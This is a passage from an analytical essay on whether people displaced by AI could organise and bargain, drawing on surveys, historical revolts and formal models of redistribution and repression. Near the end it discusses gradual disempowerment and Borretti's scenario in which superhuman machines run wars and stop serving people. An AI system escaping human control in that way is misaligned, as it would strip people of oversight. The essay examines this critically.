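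Ownership divides professionals in particular. *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic, 2023) found that in 1950, 10 per cent of Americans in the top tenth for income from capital were also in the top tenth for pay. The share is now 30 per cent. The economist Paul Krugman similarly objects to dividing society into workers and capitalists, arguing in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that neither group is homogeneous. He also expects AI to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment.

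Suppose the same AI software replaces two colleagues who did the same job for £60,000 a year. One is a woman of 52 who owns her home and has £500,000 in shares. The other is a man of 25 who rents a room and has student debt. If AI raises share prices by a fifth, she gains £100,000, more than a year and a half of her old pay, and he gains nothing. A heavy tax on company profits to fund a basic income would help him but might cost her more than she received, so they could reasonably vote for opposite policies.

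### Organising online

Easier communication is the one big advantage that displaced people would have over industrial workers in uniting. The Chartists waited a week for each issue of their newspaper, the *Northern Star*. In September 2025 young people in Nepal used Discord, a chat service, to organise protests against corruption and a ban on social media. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. More than 100,000 people then joined a Discord server to debate who should lead an interim government. They backed the former chief justice Sushila Karki, who took office within the week.

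Many of the protesters were students or had jobs, and displacement did not unite them. But the protests are good evidence that scattered people can organise. They also count against Natali's view that AI suppresses collective action whereas the printing press enabled it, because people can still talk to each other even though AI may reduce the number who work together.

Building a lasting organisation is harder than gathering people online. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2017 that movements which grow quickly online often skip the slow work through which older ones learned to make decisions together and change tactics. English workers had decades of practice at this in friendly societies before most of them signed a petition. A forum for laid-off designers can gain 50,000 members within days and still have nobody with the authority to accept an offer on their behalf. Members can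 also see which jobs the others are applying for, which may lead them to see each other as competitors.

### Would people identify with not working?

A class of people without work would need a way to describe themselves that they could accept. The survey by Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, offers a clue to how hard this might be. Google DeepMind, an AI company, supported the survey. In the summer of 2026, Jacobs asked people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what mattered about their jobs, and grouped them by what they rated highest. He also asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

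| What people valued most in their job | Share of workers | Would refuse 120% of pay to leave | Would volunteer or care for family | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

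These groups are less distinct than they look, because about a third of the workers in the table gave their top rating to more than one thing. Jacobs broke ties in favour of the rarer answer, so someone who rated both pay and purpose as very important counted as valuing purpose. The share who put pay at least joint first must therefore be higher than 26 per cent.

To measure attachment to work, Jacobs asked people whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income. The offer started at 60 per cent of their current pay and rose in steps of ten points. Just over half would have left for 80 per cent, and about three-quarters for full pay. A fifth refused even 120 per cent. That share was 16 to 18 per cent in the three western countries but 29 per cent in India, where the online sample contained unusually many graduates and city dwellers. Low earners were about as likely to refuse as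 high earners.

People can turn down hypothetical money more easily than real money, so the fifth who refused may be too high a share. But it is just as relevant that most people said they would give up their job for a secure income, which suggests that their identity does not depend on that particular job. Nobody offered the villagers of Marienthal a secure income in exchange for their jobs.

Even with a guaranteed income, people would spend their time very differently. Among those who valued pay most, 79 per cent would rest, travel or take up hobbies. More than half of those who valued status would look for other paid work or start a business. A woman who looks after her father may call herself a carer, and a man with a failing start-up may call himself a founder, so neither has much reason to march as a displaced worker. Pensioners' lives are just as varied, but they can call themselves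 pensioners without embarrassment because nobody expects them to have a job.

An identity based on what people are owed might unite displaced people better than one based on what they have lost. Campaigners for a "rightful share" in southern Africa already make their case in terms of what is owed. Natali wants displaced workers to become part-owners of the machines that replaced them, and thinks ownership could give them a new identity as well as an income. The claim about identity is doubtful. Alaskans have defended their oil dividend at the polls, but few would describe themselves primarily as dividend recipients. If every citizen owned a share, ownership also wouldn't distinguish displaced workers from anyone else.

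Jacobs also asked British workers whether the political and economic system was rigged to serve the rich and powerful. Their answers were almost unrelated to how likely they thought AI was to take their own job, but those who expected AI to do more harm to jobs in their industry tended to see the system as more rigged. Workers who were one standard deviation more pessimistic about their industry scored 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations higher on this belief, depending on what they valued in work. The link is modest, and it could run the other way, since people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI.

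Many people who expect to be replaced are fairly cheerful about it. Among those who valued purpose most and thought AI would take their job, 44 per cent expected AI to increase the amount of work in their industry. They may see their own replacement as a change of job, but see harm to a whole industry as something others are doing to people like them. If that is right, campaigners would do better to talk about what is happening to translators or call centre staff than to warn individuals about losing their jobs.

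### Would educated workers lead the displaced?

In the same survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. Earlier machines mostly displaced people with little schooling and few connections. A displaced class that included lawyers and programmers would have members who could write, raise money and run a campaign.

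Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, thinks AI is more dangerous to governments than earlier technologies were because it threatens the careers of educated people. In his theory, poverty leads to revolution only when discontented people have leaders from a "counter-elite", meaning ambitious and well-educated people who expected a high position and did not get one. He is most worried about law graduates, and points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new lawyers with reported salaries start on around $190,000 and about half on around $60,000, with almost nobody in between. Turchin expects AI to push many more into the lower-paid group.

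That list proves little, because lawyers are common among all kinds of politicians, including those whom revolutionaries overthrow. America's ratio of lawyers to people also more than doubled over forty years without a revolution. Nor is it new for graduates to miss out on graduate jobs. UnHerd cites figures from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, showing that 52 per cent of graduates are in jobs that do not require their degree a year after leaving university, and 45 per cent still are after ten years. One reader objected to Turchin that America has no bulge of angry young people and no story about a better future. Turchin agreed about the young people but thought other causes of instability mattered more. He did not really answer the second point, which may be more serious because a movement has to tell people what it wants.

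The best historical case for Turchin's argument is the wave of European revolutions in 1848. The historian Lenore O'Boyle argued in 1970 that Germany and France had "an excess of educated men" in the decades before it. Universities trained more of them than the civil service and the professions could employ, and some turned to journalism and radical politics. Britain had less of a problem because industry and commerce offered other careers, and it avoided revolution. But the timing fits only loosely, because German student numbers peaked around 1830 and then fell by about a quarter, and the revolutions came soon after bad harvests and an economic slump. Surplus graduates probably supplied leaders for the revolutions rather than causing them.

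The German revolution of 1848 also shows that such leaders may side with workers or against them. The national parliament that met in Frankfurt that May was full of judges, officials, professors and lawyers, with a handful of craftsmen and no factory workers. Its leaders wanted a constitution and a united Germany, while many artisans wanted protection from machines and competition. When a crowd rose in Frankfurt in September, the new central government called in Prussian and Austrian troops. A committee of the parliament then proposed denying the vote to servants, day labourers, journeymen and factory workers. Educated men led the argument on both sides, and democrats in the parliament helped to defeat the proposal. In 1849 the parliament passed a law giving all adult men an equal vote, but it never took effect.

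The economist Branko Milanović thinks the future of today's professionals depends on whether AI replaces them or makes them more productive. His essay with the historian Nils Gilman, *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), begins with the 3 per cent of Americans who are among both the best-paid workers and the richest owners of capital. If AI makes them more productive, they keep their salaries, buy more shares and pass their position on to their children. If it replaces them, they live on their investments alone. On this account they stay rich either way, so they have little reason to lead people displaced by AI. Graduates who have the same education but no investments are likelier to do so.

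It is too early to say that upward mobility has ended. Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, found that movement between classes in the United States was broadly stable for people born between 1945 and 1990. It declined for people from the upper and lower classes but rose for those from the middle.

In Milanović and Gilman's future society, the people at the bottom are a "redundant" population living on transfers. Milanović and Gilman think a billionaire might mobilise these people against his rivals, as factions of the Roman elite used the urban poor in the last years of the republic, but do not expect them to organise themselves. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović calls them the lumpenproletariat and expects low-paid service workers to live in constant fear of joining them.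 That fear could make the workers sympathise with the jobless, or strongly wish to keep them at a distance. The prediction about billionaires is close to what Marx believed about the Mobile Guard in 1848, but the Guard's own records did not support his belief.

Educated workers have often put defending their rank first. In *Dreams and Nightmares of the World's Middle Classes*, Therborn describes the middle classes as largely dormant while labour movements were winning the vote and the welfare state, and as more prominent when fascism and authoritarianism were on the rise. The law can also protect professions by reserving work for people with a licence, a defence that call centre workers and data entry clerks lack. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with the support of the state's social workers. The ban may well make patients safer, and it also protects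 therapists' work.

Jacobs's British data give some reason to think white-collar workers could ally with others. The more likely they thought AI was to take their job, the further left they tended to be on redistribution and corporate power. Manual and service workers showed no such pattern. The link is weak, and supporting higher taxes on the rich is much easier than spending years organising people you have little in common with.

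Educated people are probably more likely to lead the displaced if they think they can't get their old position back. A 50-year-old solicitor with a licence and a pension has good reasons to defend the profession, while a 24-year-old law graduate whom no firm will hire has debts, free time and no position to protect. But the young engineers who talk about escaping the permanent underclass are about the same age as that graduate, and for now most of them are trying to escape it alone.

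## Would people whose labour is not needed have any power to bargain?

Even with good leaders, people displaced by AI would need bargaining power. The Welsh miners who struck in 1915 had it because the navy needed their coal, but people without jobs have no work to withhold. This is the most important difference between industrial workers and people displaced by AI, and it grows with the number of jobs AI can do. People who still have jobs can strike while AI replaces only some workers, but if machines could do nearly everything, a strike would hurt only the strikers.

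Some writers think people whose labour was not needed would lose much more than wages. They argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well because they need their work, and would gradually stop doing so if they no longer needed it.

### Why look after people who bring in no money?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil, because both can fund a state without taxes on wages. They argue that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money as taxpayers and employees, and can threaten a government by voting or revolting. A state that lives on taxes from wages gains from good schools and fair courts, because educated people who trust the law earn more. If AI can do all the work more cheaply, the state can tax AI companies instead, and spending on people no longer brings a return. Governments and companies then cut that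 spending, and people who earn nothing cannot make them restore it.

The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil, because AI does not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that even oil states need. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

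Drago and Laine's argument requires AI and robots that can replace nearly everyone, a few companies and states that control them, and governments that follow financial incentives in the long run. Oil states cast doubt on the last assumption. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Neither country's ruler depended much on taxes. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced a serious threat of revolt. Norway shared its oil money without any such threat, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Drago and Laine accept both cases, but reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that a government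 with advanced AI would have much less to fear from a revolt.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also published in 2025. They say that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. If AI becomes better than people at nearly every role, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that does not, and a slow ministry will come under pressure to automate. Each will replace people for reasons that seem sensible at the time, and the changes will reinforce each other. For example, companies that need few workers can spend more on lobbying a government that needs few taxpayers. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Drago and Laine expect a small group of people to hold the power, but Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as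 a whole could lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that competition keeps pushing everyone to adopt AI and that people fail to agree on limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for also taking uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

The simplest reply is that people would keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct help to those who lose their jobs. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, warns that governments may not stay willing to help, and urges them to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. In support, it claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about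 both countries. The advice does not depend on that example, because an existing tax is easier to defend than one that people have to win after they have lost their jobs.

### How much would owners have to pay for peace?

In the invented country that illustrated Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolt and concession, 80 workers earned £10 a year each and 20 owners earned £60 each. If machines did all the work and total income stayed at £2,000, the workers would earn nothing and the owners would receive £100 each. A general strike, which would once have cost each owner £60 for every year it lasted, would then cost them nothing.

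Revolt becomes more tempting, however, because people who earn nothing have less to lose. A successful revolt would still destroy half the economy and leave the 80 with £12.50 each. In the original model every revolt succeeds, but automated policing could change that. Let *p* be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and suppose that people who try and fail get nothing afterwards. On average, revolt is then worth

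*p × £12.50*

a year to each of them. As before, they can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, and the state can tax at most half of all income and has to share it equally. The most that owners can offer without giving up power is therefore £10 in one year out of ten, or £1 a year on average. With votes for everyone, each jobless person would get £10 every year.

| Invented example: chance that a revolt succeeds | Average value of revolt to a jobless person | What the owners do | Jobless person's average income | Owner's average income |
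|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | £12.50 | cannot offer enough to prevent it | £12.50 | £0 |
| One in two | £6.25 | give everyone the vote | £10 | £60 |
| One in five | £2.50 | refuse and fight | £2.50 | £80 |
| One in twenty | £0.63 | pay a little in years of unrest | £0.63 | £97.50 |

When a revolt has an even chance, owners who refused to share power would keep £100 half the time and lose everything otherwise, which averages £50. They do better by conceding the vote and keeping £60. When the chance is one in five, fighting leaves them with £80 on average, so they fight. When it is one in twenty, small payments in years of unrest are enough to keep the peace, and the owners never have to consider sharing power. (The example ignores the damage that a failed revolt would do and the cost of the police, and it leaves out prison and death for the rebels, which would lower the payments further.)

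Whether people whose labour is not needed could bargain depends far more on policing than on the loss of the strike. Revolts have usually needed soldiers to stop defending the government. In Petrograd in 1917, the tsar fell after soldiers sent to shoot at crowds joined them. Machines would not change sides out of sympathy. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the programmer Fernando Borretti imagines a government that can assign every citizen a tireless AI intelligence analyst and has drones that easily defeat people with rifles. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, also warn that officials could use robots' sensors to track people and crush dissent, but they add that armies were not yet using fully autonomous robots widely in combat. A government that wants to fire on a crowd therefore still needs people willing to do it.

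Rebels also need to know that others will join them, a problem that Acemoglu and Robinson set aside. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that personalised news feeds make this harder. Everyone in a city square can see the crowd and knows that the others can see it too, but someone scrolling alone cannot tell how many people have seen the same post. Nepal's protesters overcame this in 2025 by gathering on one chat server, so the effect depends on which services people use and whether the government leaves them running.

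Ova also calculates that a chance for revolution lasts about four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, because people get used to being poorer. That estimate may be too short for job losses, since long-running German surveys suggest that people adapt to unemployment slowly and incompletely. But if living standards fell gradually over decades, there might never be a time when enough people felt the loss at once.

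### Redistribution or repression

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, built a fuller model in which a revolt can fail and each worker has to guess how many others will take part. The government survives with probability

*(w + c) / b*

where *w* is the wage a worker gives up by revolting, *c* is any other cost of revolting, and *b* is the benefit of having joined a revolt that succeeds. They assume that *b* rises with owners' income. If the wage is 10, the other cost 2 and the benefit 20, the government has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If automation cuts the wage to 4 and raises the benefit to 30, the chance falls to 20 per cent. So automation makes workers more dangerous to the government here, while Drago and Laine expect it to make them easier to ignore.

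A government that represents the owners can respond to the threat of revolt by slowing automation, redistributing income, or using repression. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly chose the first when he rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying he had to feed the poor. Redistribution costs more as machines take over more of the work, but repression costs roughly the same share of output however automated the economy is. Repression therefore becomes more attractive as automation advances, and a government that no longer fears revolt can let automation go further. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy ends up with repression in the long run, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is so weak that modest redistribution is enough to deal with it.

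This bleak result depends on what people compare themselves with. In the model, they have more reason to revolt as owners get richer. If they cared mainly about a decent standard of living, satisfying them would take a smaller share of the economy as it grew. Paying £10 to each of 80 people takes 40 per cent of an economy of £2,000, but only 4 per cent of one ten times as large. History does not settle which assumption is right. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a Mexican government that used repression when miners feared displacement, and American authorities who found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

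### What the vote changes

Acemoglu and Robinson's original model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In that case, the people in the invented country could elect a government that taxed the owners, so they would not need to strike or threaten anyone. They would get £10 a year even if a revolt had no chance of succeeding. If AI doubled total income to £4,000, they would get £20, twice what they used to earn by working.

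But the owners would gain a lot by ending democracy. With a one in twenty chance of revolt, each of them would have £97.50 a year without democracy and £60 with it. Acemoglu and Robinson noted in later work that poor voters impose higher taxes on the rich, which gives the rich a reason to oppose democracy. Owners who ended democracy in an industrial country might have faced a general strike and a revolt that could well succeed, but in a fully automated country they would not have to worry about the strike. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that capitalists who start out in a democracy become more willing to support a coup as automation advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely.

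Real owners are less united than this. They compete with each other, and a coup would leave each of them at the mercy of whoever led it. Rich democracies have also been stable. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found in the early 2000s that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But all of those democracies needed their citizens' labour, so their record is weak evidence about whether they would stay stable if they didn't.

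Elections could also continue but give voters less influence over policy. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite gains from keeping the public evenly divided, because it can then win a majority for a new policy at little cost. A rival elite can weaken or reverse this effect, so it matters who owns the media and the most popular chatbots.

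Democracies also differ widely in how much they redistribute. Ova reports that inequality before taxes and benefits, measured from 0 (complete equality) to 1, was almost identical in the United States (0.505) and Finland (0.512) in 2019. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Ova notes that part of the similarity before taxes comes from differences in pensions and employment, but both countries had elections and still ended up with very different levels of inequality after taxes and benefits.

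Displaced people's bargaining power also depends on their share of the electorate. The 80 jobless people in the example are a large majority. If AI displaced only one voter in ten, the other nine would decide what the displaced received, and the displaced would have bargaining power only where elections were close or other voters feared losing their own jobs.

### Courts, counties and roads

Some legal rights have value even when the holder's work does not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The authors got this without having to strike or win an election. But a judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was legal, so the money was for the piracy and not for any work that AI might take from them. Property gives similar protection, but most people who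 lose their jobs will own too little to live on, and courts can only enforce the rights that the law gives people.

Opponents of data centres have found a more direct form of pressure. UnHerd (2026) describes how commissioners in Montour County, Pennsylvania, refused to rezone land for one after residents warned that it would raise their electricity bills. In Arizona, campaigners collected enough signatures to put decisions about where to build data centres to a public vote. Politicians on both the left and the right have taken up the cause. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction nationwide. Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed letting local governments block new sites.

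AI needs data centres as factories needed workers, so residents who can refuse planning permission for them may have some of the power of strikers. But a refusal only prevents some future production, while a strike stops production that is already under way. A company that one county turns away can try another county or country, so residents have real power only if many places refuse at once, or if a site has land and electricity that the company can't easily find elsewhere. After a data centre opens, the neighbours have much less to bargain with. Even before then, they may settle for lower bills or less noise, which would leave displaced workers with nothing. A town could demand a share of the revenue in return for permission, but the money would go to people who live near data centres rather than to those who lost their work.

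People without jobs can still block roads, as Argentina's piqueteros did. France's yellow vests, most of whom had jobs, occupied roundabouts and blocked roads from November 2018. Within a month the government had cancelled a fuel tax rise and promised about €10 billion of tax cuts and income support. An automated economy would still have to move goods, so roadblocks would disrupt it.

But governments can now respond to a blockade without clearing the road. When Canadian truckers and their supporters blocked Ottawa and several border crossings in early 2022, the government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts. A court ruled two years later, long after the protest had ended, that using those powers had been unreasonable. People who depend on one monthly payment from the state would be easier to stop this way than truckers with savings, and a government could cut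 off the payment within minutes.

### Allies who still have jobs

The most useful allies of displaced people would be workers who could still halt production or trade by striking. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and later a contract that limits automation. The fewer workers an automated industry keeps, the more production each of them might be able to halt. But employers can also buy off a small group cheaply, and its members have little reason to risk very good pay for strangers.

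Staff at AI companies have had bargaining power. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within five days. The employees used their power on behalf of their boss, and they may not have it for long, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to make employers less responsive to the needs of workers in physical jobs too.

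Displaced people would do best to make agreements with workers early, while AI can do only part of the work. Unions could demand that companies pay into a fund for everyone AI displaces, including people who never worked for them.

### Who speaks for the displaced in parliament?

Politicians could take up the cause of displaced people before those people organise. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined whether this is happening. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used an AI model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model's judgements of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's about 98 per cent of the time. They then classified what each speaker proposed.

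| Proposed response to AI at work | Share of all responses mentioned | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and investment | 55.2% | economic growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | copyright, creative work and the media |
| Training | 20.6% | retraining employees |
| Compensation | 2.3% | income support |

Politicians rarely proposed compensation, meaning unemployment insurance, a basic income, shorter working hours and other ways to protect people's incomes. Yet when they described AI as a threat, lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53 per cent of what they discussed.

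Radical left parties were the clearest critics of AI. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a view described it as a threat to work, but they proposed restrictions much more often than compensation. Social democrats, whose parties grew out of the labour movement, described AI as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often, and tended to favour investment. The radical right has won votes from people whose jobs machines threaten, yet its politicians spoke about AI much as mainstream conservatives did, emphasising opportunity and national competitiveness. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

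Hardly anyone in these parliaments seems to have spoken for people who had already lost work to AI. The prominence of copyright suggests that writers, musicians and publishers do get heard. They still have work to protect, and many have organisations to lobby for them.

But the 2.3 per cent may exaggerate the neglect. An MP who called for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI would not be counted, though displaced workers would gain from the proposal. Chueri and Törnberg also counted taxes on robots as regulation, even though such taxes could pay for a basic income. The figure covers speeches rather than laws, and a government may agree on compensation in a coalition deal or with unions before anyone makes a speech about it. Most importantly, AI had displaced few people by April 2026, so politicians had few constituents asking for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that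 the people who lose from AI may not yet be numerous or settled enough to shape party politics. A better test will be whether parties change their proposals when more people lose their jobs.

### Would the owners be safe?

Many people in the technology industry hope that shares in AI companies will keep them out of the permanent underclass. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that shareholders would lose their power too. He assumes that AI can do all physical and mental work better and more cheaply than people. Machines would then produce everything, and the state would enforce the law. The small group of shareholders would do no useful work and have no army, and their wealth would consist of legal claims that the state agrees to honour.

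In a serious war, Borretti expects the state to seize the companies. When governments take private property today, output usually falls because owners stop investing and skilled people leave. Obedient machines would work just as hard for a new owner, so output would not fall. Jobless people would be unlikely to defend billionaires. In the last step of his argument, politicians and generals lose control too. Because human decisions are slow, states that let AI run their wars defeat those that don't, until the remaining leaders merely approve the machines' plans.

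The first part of this argument usefully corrects Acemoglu and colleagues, who assume that the state serves the owners. But Borretti probably separates the state from the owners too sharply. Politicians and officials own shares, and rich people pay for election campaigns. AI companies would also control the software that the army used, which would give them a form of power that a landlord or an oil investor never had. Owners can also keep their position for a long time without being useful to the state. Many British aristocrats lived on rent for generations while doing little that the state needed, partly because seizing one estate would have alarmed everyone else who owned property.

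The last two steps of Borretti's argument conflict. The state's seizure of the companies works only if the machines obey their legal owner, but he later doubts that superhuman machines would keep serving people. He could answer that the machines become more capable between the two steps. Even then, the outcome depends on countries failing to agree on any limits to military AI, which is possible but far from certain.

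Owners might also need ordinary people as customers. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which many goods are cheap only because companies make them in huge numbers. If most people can't afford them, mass production shrinks and owners may become poorer too. This gives owners as a group a reason to support transfers, but each company would prefer that the others pay for them. Drago and Laine doubt that owners would need a mass market, since companies and states could trade land, energy and computing power among themselves.

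If Borretti is even partly right, shareholders and displaced people would both depend on a state that did not need them. Both groups would be safer with independent courts and elections that could remove a government.
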